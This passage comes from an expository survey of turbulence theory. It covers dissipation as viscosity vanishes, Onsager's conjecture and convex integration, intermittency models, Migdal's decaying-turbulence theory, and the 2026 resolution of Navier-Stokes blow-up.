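Any exponent above 1 therefore forces *D* towards zero. In the simulations, the exponent rose past 1 as the Reynolds number increased, and extrapolation gave 1.066. With that exponent, *D* must fall at least as fast as $\mathrm{Re}^{-0.049}$, and the measured decline came close to that rate. At that rate, a tenfold rise in the Reynolds number lowers *D* by only 11 per cent.

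The extrapolated exponent has an uncertainty of 0.069, so it could still be 1. A curve that returns to 1 also fits the data, though less closely. Measurements in the atmosphere, at much higher Reynolds numbers, gave 1.03 ± 0.03 for a closely related exponent. The published version, *Turbulence without Walls* (2025), states only that the simulations "indicate the likelihood" of vanishing dissipation. *Efficiency of turbulence* (2025) reports a separate set of box simulations in which *D* begins to level off near a Reynolds number of 10,000. *Mach-number-dependent dissipative anomaly in isothermal compressible turbulence* (2026) describes two mechanisms that could keep dissipation finite in a compressible gas: the energy cascade and an extra contribution from work done by pressure.

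No one has proved whether *D* approaches a positive constant or zero as Re increases. Charles Doering and Ciprian Foias proved in 2002 that *D* cannot grow without limit for forced flow in a box, but their upper bound allows both possibilities. The four-fifths law does not settle the question either. Iyer and colleagues point out that it would hold even if *D* fell, as long as *D* fell more slowly than 1/Re.

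The law is therefore well supported for wakes and rough walls, false for smooth pipes, and uncertain for a box without walls. Eyink suspects that solid surfaces are essential, since every laboratory flow that supports the law has one, including the flow behind a grid. Even if *D* falls as $\mathrm{Re}^{-0.049}$, most of the puzzle remains, because velocity gradients still become infinitely steep as the viscosity goes to zero.

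### Onsager's threshold

In the 1940s, Lars Onsager, a theoretical chemist at Yale, asked what equations such a flow obeys as viscosity approaches zero. The obvious candidates are the Euler equations, which have no viscosity, but their smooth solutions conserve kinetic energy when there is no external force, because the nonlinear and pressure terms only move energy from place to place. Onsager noted in 1949 that the usual proof of energy conservation fails if the velocity has no derivatives. He wrote that turbulent dissipation "could take place just as readily without the final assistance by viscosity".

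An equation containing derivatives needs a new meaning when those derivatives don't exist. Averaging the velocity over a small region of size *r* makes it smooth. A velocity field is called a weak solution if the averaged equations hold for every *r*.

Blurring also leads to Onsager's condition. Let $\bar{\mathbf u}$ be the blurred velocity. Its equation contains an extra stress,

$$\tau=\overline{\mathbf u\mathbf u}-\bar{\mathbf u}\,\bar{\mathbf u},$$

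which has the same origin as the Reynolds stress. The blurred flow passes energy to smaller eddies at a rate equal to this stress times the gradient of $\bar{\mathbf u}$. Adding a constant to the velocity changes neither factor, so both depend only on velocity differences across distances of about *r*. Suppose these differences are at most of order $r^h$. The stress is then at most of order $r^{2h}$ and the gradient of order $r^h/r$, so the energy flux is at most of order

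$$r^{2h}\times r^{h-1}=r^{3h-1}.$$

In a smooth flow *h* is 1, and blurring over a distance ten times smaller cuts the flux a hundredfold. If *h* is 1/2, the flux falls about threefold. For the flux not to vanish as *r* goes to zero, *h* must be 1/3 or less. If the flow loses energy, the flux cannot vanish, because the loss cannot depend on the blurring distance. A frictionless flow that dissipates energy must therefore have places where *h* is no more than 1/3.

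Kolmogorov had found the same exponent by assuming that the statistics of small eddies depend only on ε. Onsager's argument uses no statistics and applies to each individual flow. It also sets a limit on the exponent rather than its exact value, so the velocity may be much rougher in some places than in others. Eyink extends the argument to a slowly declining *D*. If *D* declines at the rate Iyer and colleagues found, the limit on *h* rises only from 0.333 to 0.355.

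Roughness alone does not guarantee dissipation. At a vortex sheet, two layers of fluid slide past each other at different speeds, so the velocity jumps and *h* is zero. Drivas gives a short proof that such sheets conserve energy. Shocks in the Burgers equation are just as abrupt, but they do dissipate energy.

Onsager never published his derivation. In 1990 Eyink asked two experts on the Navier-Stokes equations about the claim and learned that mathematicians did not know of it. He published a proof in 1994, under a stronger assumption than Onsager's. The same year Peter Constantin, Weinan E and Edriss Titi published a much simpler proof that used the blurring argument above. They assumed only that the average of $|\delta\mathbf u|^3$ shrinks faster than *r*, rather than a limit on *h* at every point. In 2000 Eyink went through Onsager's research notes at Yale and found essentially a complete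 proof from the 1940s.

### Building flows that lose energy

The converse, that frictionless flows with *h* below 1/3 can lose energy, took much longer to prove. In 1993, Vladimir Scheffer produced the first weak solution that fails to conserve energy. In his example, a fluid at rest begins to move with no force acting on it, and later stops. Alexander Shnirelman found another, but both flows were far rougher than those Onsager had in mind.

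Camillo De Lellis and László Székelyhidi then used convex integration, a method that goes back to John Nash's work on wrinkling a surface to fit into a small space without stretching it. They start with a smooth flow that does not quite satisfy the Euler equations. The error is an extra stress, like the one produced by averaging. They then add a fine, rapid oscillation to the velocity. The oscillation averages to zero, but its square does not, because the average of $(a\cos Nx)^2$ is $a^2/2$. They choose the amplitude *a* at each point so that this average cancels the error. The new oscillation creates errors of its own, but these are smaller if *N* is large enough, and a still finer oscillation cancels most of them. Repeating this forever gives a velocity that satisfies the Euler equations in the weak sense. It stays continuous because the amplitudes shrink, while its gradients grow without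 bound because the wavelengths shrink faster. The mathematician can choose in advance how the total energy changes with time.

It is hard to keep the final flow smooth enough, because the faster the wavelength has to shrink between steps, the rougher the flow becomes. De Lellis and Székelyhidi first reached exponents just below 1/10. Philip Isett raised the limit to 1/5 in *Hölder Continuous Euler Flows in Three Dimensions with Compact Support in Time* (2012), and *Transporting microstructure and dissipative Euler flows* (2013) gave a shorter proof. Tristan Buckmaster's *Onsager's conjecture almost everywhere in time* (2013) came arbitrarily close to 1/3 at almost every moment.

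Isett (2016), in *A Proof of Onsager's Conjecture*, reached every exponent below 1/3 at all times. He built the oscillations from "Mikado flows", bundles of thin, straight jets that do not touch. Between steps he replaced the approximate flow with short-lived exact Euler solutions and glued them together, which confined the errors to brief intervals. His flows, like Scheffer's, start from rest and return to it. Soon afterwards, Buckmaster, De Lellis, Székelyhidi and Vlad Vicol constructed flows whose energy only decreases.

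The case of exactly 1/3 remains open, as Isett noted in *On the Endpoint Regularity in Onsager's Conjecture* (2017). Convex integration currently fails there, according to *Fine dissipative properties of Euler solutions with measure first derivatives* (2025). The case matters because, in Drivas's view, flows with an average roughness of exactly 1/3 are natural candidates for real turbulence. He guesses that they can lose energy, but says recent results have weakened his reasons for thinking so.

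### Do real flows approach these solutions?

Onsager's conjecture concerns fluids with no viscosity, so explaining the zeroth law requires showing that Navier-Stokes flows approach energy-losing Euler solutions as their viscosity goes to zero. Drivas shows that if structure functions stay below a fixed power of *r* at every Reynolds number, as experiments and simulations indicate, then some sequence of Navier-Stokes flows with decreasing viscosity converges to a weak Euler solution. But the theorem assumes this bound, and different sequences may have different limits. It also leaves open whether the limit loses energy.

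Nobody has shown that flows made by convex integration arise in this way. The method gives infinitely many solutions from the same starting velocity, and some of them gain energy, which an unforced viscous flow cannot do. *Dissipation anomaly and anomalous dissipation in incompressible fluid flows* (2023) also states that these flows do not come from Navier-Stokes solutions with Kolmogorov's dissipation range, the sizes at which friction removes energy.

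Frictionless flows that lose energy can exist mathematically without describing how a slightly viscous fluid behaves. Convex integration produces such flows in two dimensions. But *Dissipation concentration in two-dimensional fluids* (2025) points out that two-dimensional viscous flows approach solutions that conserve energy as viscosity goes to zero, unless their initial rate of rotation is very irregular.

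In three dimensions, mathematicians have constructed Navier-Stokes flows whose dissipation does not vanish with the viscosity, by choosing an external force for the purpose. Cheskidov and Peng (2025), in *Anomalous Dissipation at Onsager-Critical Regularity*, describe the first such construction, by Elia Bruè and De Lellis. All three velocity components depend on only two coordinates, and the third component then obeys the same equation as a dye carried by the other two:

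$$\frac{\partial u_3}{\partial t}+\mathbf v\cdot\nabla u_3=\nu\nabla^2u_3 ,$$

where **v** is the two-dimensional velocity. The force makes **v** stir the "dye" into ever thinner filaments, at a pace that would make them infinitely thin in a finite time. Friction smooths the filaments out before then, and removes a fixed amount of kinetic energy however low the viscosity is. Later versions have velocities almost as smooth as Onsager's limit allows.

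Bruè and De Lellis needed very precise stirring, but Li (2026) proved in *Stability of Anomalous Dissipation for the Forced Three-Dimensional Navier–Stokes Equations* that the dissipation persists under certain small changes to the stirring's geometry, so it does not depend on perfect tuning. *An Annular Spiral Construction for Anomalous Dissipation in the Forced Navier-Stokes Equations* (2026) adds another designed flow, also driven by a force. These examples show that the Navier-Stokes equations permit finite dissipation as viscosity approaches zero, but they do not explain why it occurs in the wake of a disk, where no one designs the stirring.

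Without a force or walls, a flow that starts smooth cannot immediately show dissipation that persists as viscosity approaches zero. As long as the Euler solution with the same starting conditions stays smooth, the viscous flow converges to it and the dissipation vanishes in proportion to the viscosity. Dissipation could persist in this limit only if the Euler solution broke down first. (OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) proved that a viscous flow can also break down at a fixed viscosity, but that is separate from the zero-viscosity limit.) Behind a grid or a disk, steep gradients have a more ordinary source in the layer of slowed fluid at the solid surface, which becomes thinner as the viscosity falls.

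## Why was Kolmogorov's theory not exact?

K41 predicts that the structure function of order *p*, the average *p*-th power of the velocity difference across a distance *r*, grows as $r^{p/3}$ in the inertial range. The prediction is exact for order three and nearly right for order two, but at higher orders the measured exponents fall increasingly far below *p*/3. The reason is intermittency, which means that intense small-scale motion comes in rare bursts. These bursts stand out more from the average at smaller distances, and K41 leaves them out because it uses only the average dissipation rate ε.

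### Landau's objection

Lev Landau raised the problem at a meeting in Kazan in 1942 and again in a footnote to his 1944 textbook on fluid mechanics, both times so briefly that physicists still discuss what he meant. Apolinário (2020), in *Large Fluctuations in Stochastic Models of Turbulence*, gives a version in which air passes through a grid with unevenly spaced bars. Suppose the dissipation rate is 1 unit behind one half of the grid and 3 units behind the other. If K41 holds in each half with the same constants, the sixth-order structure function of the whole flow is proportional to $(1^2+3^2)/2=5$. But the average rate is 2, so K41 applied to the whole flow gives $2^2=4$. The constant therefore cannot be the same for the whole flow as for its halves.

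The mismatch is only 3 per cent at order two and disappears at order three. The small mismatch at order two may be why the constant in the two-thirds law looks universal. Apolinário quotes a value of 2.0 ± 0.4 from many kinds of flow, which is too imprecise to show an effect of a few per cent.

Turbulence is uneven even behind a regular grid. In 1949 George Batchelor and Alan Townsend at Cambridge recorded the velocity there with a hot wire and looked at its rate of change, which brings out the small eddies. The signal had quiet stretches interrupted by bursts. They measured this unevenness with the flatness, which is the average fourth power of the signal divided by the square of its average square. The flatness is 3 for a signal whose values follow a bell curve, and 6 for one that does so half the time and is zero otherwise. They found values above 3, which rose with each further derivative,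 as smaller eddies were brought out.

Velocity differences behave in the same way. Pandit and colleagues report that the velocity at a single point has a nearly bell-shaped distribution, but that the difference in velocity between two points has a distribution with heavier tails the closer together the points are.

### How bursts change the exponents

High-order averages of velocity differences depend mostly on the rarest, largest values. Suppose 99 of 100 readings are 1 m/s and one is 10 m/s. The average square is 1.99, and the 10 m/s reading accounts for about half of it. The average sixth power is about 10,000, and the same reading accounts for more than 99.9 per cent of it.

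This changes a scaling exponent only if the bursts become more extreme at smaller distances. In 1978 Uriel Frisch, Pierre-Louis Sulem and Mark Nelkin published a simple model in which they do. Each generation of eddies is half the size of the last and fills only a fraction β of its volume. After *n* generations, the active part of the fluid is a fraction $\beta^n$ of the whole, but it still has to pass on all the energy. The rate there is $\varepsilon/\beta^n$, so

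$$S_p\approx\beta^n\left(\frac{\varepsilon r}{\beta^n}\right)^{p/3}.$$

If β is 0.9, ten halvings leave 35 per cent of the fluid active. By then $S_2$ is 30 per cent below the K41 value and $S_6$ is almost three times above it. Because $\beta^n$ is itself a power of *r*, the exponents become

$$\zeta_p=\frac p3+0.15\left(1-\frac p3\right),$$

or 0.72 at order two, 1 at order three and 1.85 at order six. A plot of these exponents against *p* is a straight line, whereas the measured exponents follow a curve, so active regions must differ in strength.

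### The lognormal model

Kolmogorov and Obukhov published their own correction in 1962. They replaced ε with $\varepsilon_r$, the dissipation rate averaged over a ball of radius *r*, which varies from place to place. The structure function becomes

$$S_p=C_p\,\overline{\varepsilon_r^{\,p/3}}\;r^{p/3}.$$

They also needed a distribution for $\varepsilon_r$. If each generation of eddies multiplies the local rate by an independent random factor, the logarithm of $\varepsilon_r$ is a sum of many random terms. Such sums tend towards a bell-shaped distribution, so Kolmogorov and Obukhov took $\varepsilon_r$ to be lognormal. Its logarithm has a variance that grows with the number of generations:

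$$\sigma^2=A+\mu\ln\frac Lr ,$$

where *L* is the size of the large eddies, *A* depends on the flow and μ is a constant to be measured. For a lognormal quantity with mean ε, the average of $\varepsilon_r^{\,q}$ is $\varepsilon^q e^{q(q-1)\sigma^2/2}$. Setting $q=p/3$ gives

$$\zeta_p=\frac p3-\frac{\mu}{18}\,p(p-3).$$

At order six this is $2-\mu$, or 1.75 for μ = 0.25, a typical measured value.

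The formula fails at high orders. With μ = 0.25, the exponents peak near order 13 and then decline. A declining exponent would require velocity differences to grow without limit as the Reynolds number rises, so the fluid would eventually exceed the speed of sound and no longer be incompressible. The weak assumption is the bell-shaped distribution. A sum of random terms approaches that distribution for typical values, but not necessarily for the rare extremes that dominate high orders.

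In 1974 Kraichnan objected to any use of $\varepsilon_r$. Velocity differences in the inertial range depend on the energy passing through it, and no one has shown from the equations that the local dissipation rate controls these differences.

### The multifractal picture

The scaling symmetry of the equations without viscosity allows any exponent *h*. K41 sets *h* = 1/3 everywhere to keep the energy flow the same at every size. In the 1980s Giorgio Parisi and Uriel Frisch pointed out that only the average energy flow has to be the same at every size, so they let *h* vary from place to place.

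Suppose that the places where velocity differences grow as $r^h$ form a set of dimension *D*(*h*), which would be 2 for a surface, 1 for a line, and possibly a fraction. The chance of being within a distance *r* of that set is proportional to $r^{3-D(h)}$. Its contribution to $S_p$ is therefore of order $r^{ph}\,r^{3-D(h)}$, and at small distances the contribution with the smallest exponent wins:

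$$\zeta_p=\min_h\left[\,ph+3-D(h)\,\right].$$

The Burgers equation is an easy check. Its solutions have *h* = 0 at shocks and *h* = 1 elsewhere, so the exponent is the smaller of *p* and 1, which agrees with the direct calculation.

Nobody knows how to calculate *D*(*h*) from the Navier-Stokes equations. Physicists infer it from measured exponents, so the picture gives no independent prediction for order six. But with the inferred *D*(*h*) and a rule for the size at which friction stops the cascade, they can calculate how averages of the velocity gradients grow with the Reynolds number.

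*Unified multifractal description of longitudinal and transverse intermittency in fully developed turbulence* (2026) does this for simulations. Averages of longitudinal gradients, in which the velocity changes along its own direction, depend only on the longitudinal exponents. Averages of transverse gradients depend on structure functions that mix both kinds of velocity difference. But this result assumes that the longitudinal velocity difference determines where friction takes over. If the transverse difference determined it, averages of longitudinal gradients, rather than transverse ones, would depend on mixed structure functions.

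### She and Leveque's formula

Zhen-Su She and Emmanuel Leveque based their 1994 model on the most intense events. Experiments and simulations had shown that regions of very fast rotation form thin tubes. According to Pandit and colleagues, the first experimental evidence came from bubbles that collected in the low pressure inside the tubes.

She and Leveque made three assumptions. The most intense dissipation, averaged over a distance *r*, grows as $r^{-2/3}$ when *r* shrinks. It lies on filaments, which have dimension 1, so the chance of meeting one is proportional to $r^2$. A simple rule, with one unknown number *b*, connects averages of successive orders. The average of $\varepsilon_r^{\,q}$ then varies as *r* to the power

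$$\tau_q=-\frac{2q}{3}+2\left(1-b^q\right).$$

The average of $\varepsilon_r$ itself is ε at every distance, so $\tau_1$ must be zero, which fixes *b* at 2/3. Substituting this into the 1962 formula for $S_p$ gives

$$\zeta_p=\frac p9+2\left[1-\left(\frac23\right)^{p/3}\right],$$

and $\zeta_6=\tfrac69+2\left(1-\tfrac49\right)=1.78$.

The formula contains no constant fitted to velocity data, but it depends heavily on the assumed shape of the structures. If the most intense dissipation lay on sheets instead of filaments, the same derivation would give a sixth-order exponent of 1.56. The observed tubes are regions of strong rotation, and the strongest dissipation doesn't always occur there.

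### What the measurements show

| Order | K41 | Lognormal, μ = 0.25 | She and Leveque |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 2.00 | 1.75 | 1.78 |
| 12 | 4.00 | 2.50 | 2.94 |
| 18 | 6.00 | 2.25 | 3.82 |

In 1984 Fabien Anselmet, Yves Gagne, Emil Hopfinger and Robert Antonia published exponents up to order 18, measured in a jet and a duct. Their value at order six was about 1.8. Later experiments and simulations have mostly given values between 1.7 and 1.8, which rules out K41's value of 2.

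For a time, the exponents did not seem universal, because they appeared to vary between experiments and even between positions in the same flow. Procaccia and Sreenivasan (2007), in *The State of the Art in Hydrodynamic Turbulence*, attribute this to analyses that treated the flow as the same in every direction when it wasn't. The evidence for universal exponents improved once researchers separated out the directional part, which fades at smaller distances, though Procaccia and Sreenivasan did not consider the matter settled.

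High orders are harder to measure because they depend on so few events, but some exponents appear to stop growing as the order increases. *Scaling exponents saturate in three-dimensional isotropic turbulence* (2020) found in very large simulations that the exponents for transverse velocity differences level off at about 2. *Experimental Evidence for Longitudinal Scaling Exponent Saturation in Shear Turbulence* (2026) used nanoscale and conventional probes in a turbulent shear flow and found longitudinal exponents that approach 2.2 ± 0.1 at high orders, which is consistent with levelling off.

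The levelling appeared at a Taylor Reynolds number $\mathrm{Re}_\lambda$ of about 1,400 but not at 400. The Taylor Reynolds number is calculated from the typical velocity fluctuation and a length derived from the velocity gradients, and it grows roughly as the square root of the ordinary Reynolds number.

If the exponents level off, the highest-order averages come from abrupt jumps in velocity whose size does not depend on *r*, much like the shocks of the Burgers equation. Only the chance of finding a jump between the two points changes with distance. With an exponent of 2.2, halving the distance makes a jump 4.6 times less likely. The exponents do not level off in either formula. The lognormal exponents eventually fall, while those of She and Leveque keep rising by at least 1/9 per order and reach 2.94 at order 12, well above the apparent limit of 2.2.

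Agreement at order six is therefore weak support for either model. Every serious formula must give 0 at order zero and 1 at order three, so a gentle curve through those points cannot be far off at order six. The difference between 1.75 and 1.78 changes $S_6$ by a factor of only about 1.2 over a thousandfold range of distances, and a slight change in μ would remove that difference. The lognormal model fits a constant, She and Leveque assume a shape, and the multifractal picture takes a whole function from the data.

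None of the three follows from the Navier-Stokes equations. Procaccia and Sreenivasan note that no one has even proved that structure functions are power laws. The obstacle is again the closure problem, which is worse here because the higher-order averages involve several different times.

### A case where the exponents can be derived

Physicists did derive such exponents for a simpler problem, a dye carried by a random flow, using a model Kraichnan introduced in 1968. The velocity in the model is random, with a bell-shaped distribution, and does not solve the Navier-Stokes equations. The average squared difference in velocity between two points a distance $r$ apart grows as $r^\xi$, where one can choose ξ. The velocity also changes so fast that its value at one moment is independent of its value at the next.

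This last property removes the closure problem because it reduces averages that involve both the velocity and the dye to averages of the dye alone. The equation for the average product of the dye concentration at *N* points then contains only that average and the one for *N* − 2 points, so one can in principle solve the equations in order.

Matching powers of *r* on the two sides gives an exponent of $\tfrac N2(2-\xi)$ for the structure function of order *N*, the analogue of K41. But a linear equation can have further solutions that matching misses. A one-variable example is

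$$r\frac{dF}{dr}-aF=r^b, \qquad F=\frac{r^b}{b-a}+c\,r^a .$$

Matching powers gives only the $r^b$ term. If $a$ is smaller than $b$, the other term, $c r^a$, is larger at small distances. Its exponent comes from the left side of the equation, and its coefficient depends on conditions at large distances.

In 1995 three groups found that the dye has solutions of this second kind, called zero modes, and that these dominate from order four upwards. In three dimensions and for small ξ, the exponent is

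$$\frac N2(2-\xi)-\frac{N(N-2)}{10}\,\xi ,$$

apart from terms of order $\xi^2$. For ξ = 0.1 and *N* = 6, matching gives 5.70 and the true value is about 5.46.

Procaccia and Sreenivasan explain the zero modes physically by following a group of fluid particles as the flow spreads them apart. The correction comes entirely from changes in the group's shape, such as the proportions of a triangle or tetrahedron, and not from its growth. Certain averages over shapes and sizes stay constant even though every individual group changes, and these averages determine the exponents. The same explanation holds for a dye in a real turbulent flow, although no one can calculate the exponents analytically in that case.

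In the Kraichnan model, exponents that dimensional analysis misses follow from the equation of motion, and theorists can calculate them without a fitted constant. The dye can be intermittent even when the flow that stirs it is not. But the dye does not affect the flow, so its equation is linear. Turbulent velocity carries itself, which makes its equation nonlinear. In 2007 Procaccia and Sreenivasan considered it unclear whether the insight from the model would apply to the velocity, and no one has yet derived the velocity exponents in this way.

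### Migdal's theory of decaying turbulence

Alexander Migdal, a physicist at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, has proposed a solution for turbulence that decays without stirring. *Geometric Solution of Turbulence as Diffusion in Loop Space* (Migdal, 2025) replaces K41 for this case rather than correcting it.

The theory follows the circulation Γ, which is the velocity added up along a closed loop *C*. Its central quantity is the average

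$$\Psi[C]=\overline{e^{\,i\Gamma/\nu}},$$

taken over random starting velocities. Knowing Ψ for every loop amounts to knowing the statistics of all the circulations. Migdal shows that Ψ obeys a linear equation with no missing terms, but the equation has infinitely many variables, because a loop can have any shape. Eberhard Hopf had found a linear equation of this sort for the velocity in the early 1950s, and nobody could solve it.

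Migdal's equation is easier to handle after a Fourier transform, which replaces the loops with another set of curves. Approximating each loop by a polygon with *N* corners gives an explicit family of solutions, which Migdal calls the Euler ensemble, though it does not solve the Euler equations. Each solution is a random walk around the corners of a regular star polygon, with every step going either clockwise or anticlockwise. The walk has to close, so the angle of each step must be a rational fraction of a full turn. Averaging over all such fractions is a problem in number theory, and it brings the Riemann zeta function into the results. Finally, Migdal takes *N* to infinity and the viscosity to zero, holding $\nu N^2$ fixed.

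The theory predicts that the typical eddy size grows as $\sqrt t$ and the kinetic energy falls as $t^{-5/4}$. The slope of the energy spectrum steepens continuously from 0 for large eddies to −7/2 for small ones, so the spectrum has no $k^{-5/3}$ range.

In older theories, how fast the energy decays depends on the largest eddies at the start. These theories predict that energy falls as $t^{-6/5}$ if the initial spectrum grows as $k^2$ at small wavenumbers, and as $t^{-10/7}$ if it grows as $k^4$. Rodhiya and Sreenivasan (2026), in *The asymptotic state of decaying turbulence*, simulated both cases for up to about 200,000 turnover times of the initial large eddies. The decay exponent settled at about 1.25 in the $k^2$ case, as Migdal predicted, rather than at 6/5, or 1.2. In the $k^4$ case it stayed near 10/7, or 1.43.

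Other results were mixed too. The slope of the second-order structure function followed Migdal's curve in both cases, and an initial $k^{-5/3}$ range soon disappeared. But Rodhiya and Sreenivasan did not see the predicted $k^{-7/2}$ tail, which friction might have hidden at these Reynolds numbers.

Migdal replied that enstrophy is a fairer test than total energy, because total energy depends on the largest eddies, which vary with the initial conditions and the size of the box. Enstrophy is the average squared rate of rotation, and it depends mostly on small eddies. In Migdal's analysis of the $k^4$ runs, enstrophy fell with eddy size as predicted.

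Even if this reply is accepted, the predicted decay in time does not match the measurements. Friction removes energy at a rate proportional to the enstrophy, so if energy falls as $t^{-n}$, enstrophy must fall as $t^{-n-1}$. Rodhiya and Sreenivasan measured an enstrophy exponent of 2.42 in the $k^4$ case, while Migdal predicted 2.25. They attribute the agreement in terms of eddy size to two deviations that cancel, because the turbulence decayed faster than predicted and the eddies also grew faster.

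Migdal and Wang (2026), in *Number Theory of Decaying Turbulence 3*, accept that energy and enstrophy cannot follow different laws. They also qualify the main prediction, saying that in an infinite flow the decaying part of the energy falls as $1/t$, and the exponent rises to 5/4 only if something cuts off the spectrum at large sizes. The simulated box is too large to provide that cutoff, so they have to fit one at a wavelength 21 times smaller than the box in the $k^2$ case and 38 times smaller in the $k^4$ case. The match at 1.25 is therefore less impressive than it first looked.

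They prefer to test the shape of the spectrum. The theory describes an infinite Reynolds number, so they extrapolate the simulation data to that limit and find agreement to 1 per cent. This is the best evidence for the theory so far, because the slope changes considerably over the range they fit. But the range covers only a factor of four in wavenumber, and they adjust the height and horizontal position of the curve. At about twice the highest wavenumber in that range, the extrapolated data fall 41 per cent below the theory.

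Experiments reach higher Reynolds numbers, with $\mathrm{Re}_\lambda$ up to 5,779 in a wind tunnel at a Max Planck institute. There, the theory fits the second-order structure function better than standard formulas do at large distances, but fails at smaller ones. At about a third of the size of the large eddies, the measured exponent is 0.50 and the predicted one is 0.82, and the gap widens as the Reynolds number rises. Migdal and Wang suggest that the turbulence had not decayed for long enough. Measurements further down the tunnel could test this.

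Migdal and Wang also analyse an experiment with an isolated blob of turbulence in a tank, where the dissipation rate fell as $t^{-2.41}$. For this case, the theory predicts an exponent of 2 and allows at most 2.25. They consider the blob too small, uneven and weak to be a fair test.

The derivation is also incomplete. Bruè and De Lellis (2025), in *Some rigorous remarks on Migdal's momentum loop equation*, gave the loop equation a precise meaning for weak solutions whose statistics are the same everywhere, and confirmed that the Euler ensemble solves the polygon version. But they proved that the transformed curves cannot have an ordinary probability distribution, except in trivial cases. They also could not show that the error from one term in Migdal's polygon approximation becomes small. Migdal acknowledges that the limit of infinitely many corners remains unproved.

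A complete proof of these steps would show that the Euler ensemble is a solution, but not that real flows approach it. Bruè and De Lellis call the assumption that they do an ergodic hypothesis "of sort", meaning roughly that the flow eventually explores all the states in the family evenly. The theory also does not yet explain the exponents that K41 gets wrong. Migdal expects the higher-order averages to be calculable with some effort, but has so far worked out only the second-order structure function, so there is no predicted sixth-order exponent to compare with the measured 1.7 to 1.8.

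## Can solutions of the equations break down?

Theories of turbulence assume that the Navier-Stokes equations keep giving a definite velocity at every point. A flow that starts smooth stays smooth for a while, but its speed might then grow without bound in a finite time, which mathematicians call blow-up. The regularity problem is whether this can happen in three dimensions. It was open until 2026, when proofs in September and November showed that it can, first for a fluid pushed by a smooth external force and then for one with no external force.

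### Four alternatives

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for an answer to this question. In the official problem statement, Fefferman asks for a proof of any one of four alternatives. In all of them the viscosity is positive, there are no walls, and the starting velocity is smooth, meaning it has derivatives of every order.

- A: In infinite space, with no external force, every flow whose starting velocity dies away fast enough at large distances stays smooth forever, with bounded kinetic energy.
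- B: With no external force, every flow that repeats periodically in space stays smooth forever.
- C: In infinite space, there is a starting velocity and a smooth force for which no smooth solution with bounded energy lasts forever.
- D: There is a starting velocity and a smooth force, both periodic in space, for which no smooth periodic solution lasts forever.

A and C could both be true, because A covers only fluids with no external force acting on them. Solutions might break down under a carefully chosen external force but never without one.

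Mathematicians had long known that two-dimensional flows stay smooth, even without viscosity. In three dimensions, they knew that a flow stays smooth forever if it starts out weak enough, and that any smooth flow stays smooth for some short time. They also knew that a viscous flow can break down only if its speed becomes unbounded. The speed of a frictionless flow may stay finite during a breakdown, but the fastest local rate of rotation must grow so quickly that its total over time is infinite.

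### Leray's turbulent solutions

Jean Leray proved in 1934 that the Navier-Stokes equations always have a solution for all time if one accepts weak solutions, which need not be smooth. When no external force acts on the fluid, the kinetic energy of Leray's solutions plus the heat produced by friction never exceeds the starting kinetic energy. Leray called them turbulent solutions, linking turbulence with a possible loss of smoothness.

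Vladimir Scheffer, and later Luis Caffarelli, Robert Kohn and Louis Nirenberg, limited how many points of breakdown such a solution can have. For a suitable class of weak solutions, they proved that all these points can be covered, in space and time, by small cylinders whose radii add up to as little as one likes, where a cylinder of radius *r* lasts for a time $r^2$. A singularity that lasted for a time *T* would need at least $T/r^2$ cylinders of radius *r*. Their radii would add up to at least $T/r$, which grows as *r* shrinks. So no singularity can persist for any length of time, even if it moves.

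Leray did not prove that the starting velocity determines the weak solution. Tristan Buckmaster and Vlad Vicol used convex integration, which also produces frictionless flows that lose energy, to show that weak solutions with finite energy are not unique, but their solutions were rougher than Leray's. Dallas Albritton, Elia Bruè and Maria Colombo then found two different solutions of Leray's kind that start from rest under the same force, although that force is singular at the starting time.

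Their idea is easiest to see in a flow that spreads out from a point while keeping its shape. Suppose a disturbance grows, relative to this flow, as $t^b$ with *b* positive. The disturbance is zero at the start and present at every later time, so the disturbed and undisturbed flows begin identically but then differ. *On the non-uniqueness of solutions of the axi-symmetric swirl-free Navier-Stokes equations, II* (2026) applies this idea, with a computer-assisted proof, to flows that are symmetric about an axis and do not rotate around it.

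Smooth solutions are unique for as long as they stay smooth. But if a flow blows up, Leray's theorem guarantees only that the solution can be continued in at least one way. There may be several ways, in which case the equations would not determine which one the flow follows.

### Why bounded energy is not enough

Energy seems a natural way to rule out blow-up, because an unforced fluid cannot gain any. The difficulty is that a small region can move very fast without containing much energy. If **u** solves the unforced equations, then so does

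$$\mathbf u_\lambda(\mathbf x,t)=\frac1\lambda\,\mathbf u\!\left(\frac{\mathbf x}{\lambda},\frac{t}{\lambda^2}\right)$$

for any positive λ, with the same viscosity. (Without viscosity one may multiply speeds by any power $\lambda^h$, but with it only *h* = −1 works.) At half the size, the flow is twice as fast and runs through its motions in a quarter of the time. Its energy is proportional to the speed squared times the volume, or $\lambda^{-2}\lambda^3=\lambda$, so it has half the energy.

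If a flow turned into a copy of itself at half the size, then a quarter, and so on, its speed would double at each stage and its energy would halve. Each stage would take a quarter as long as the one before, so infinitely many stages would take only $1+\tfrac14+\tfrac1{16}+\ldots=\tfrac43$ times as long as the first. The energy budget does not rule this out. The total heat produced by friction would also halve at each stage, and the Reynolds number would stay the same, so viscosity would never come to dominate. In two dimensions, every copy would have the same energy, so a limit on energy would constrain small copies as much as large ones.

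One way to rule out blow-up would be to bound a quantity that does not shrink with the copies, such as the cube of the speed added up over all space. Luis Escauriaza, Gregory Seregin and Vladimír Šverák proved that an unforced flow stays smooth as long as this total stays bounded. But nobody knew how to bound it from the starting velocity.

In *Finite time blowup for an averaged three-dimensional Navier-Stokes equation* (2014), Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, showed that this was more than a lack of ingenuity. He replaced the nonlinear term with a specially averaged version. The new term still conserves energy and obeys essentially all the upper bounds that mathematicians use for the real one, yet some solutions of the modified equation blow up. An argument based only on energy and those bounds would also apply to the modified equation, where its conclusion is false, so any proof of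 alternative A had to use some finer property of the real equations. Tao also thought the construction suggested a route to blow-up in the real equations, and he was inclined to expect it, "albeit for a very small set of initial data".

### From simulations to layered flows

Few others expected a singularity at the time. Diego Córdoba, of the Institute for Mathematical Sciences in Madrid, says in Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* that ten years ago "nobody believed there was a singularity for Navier-Stokes".

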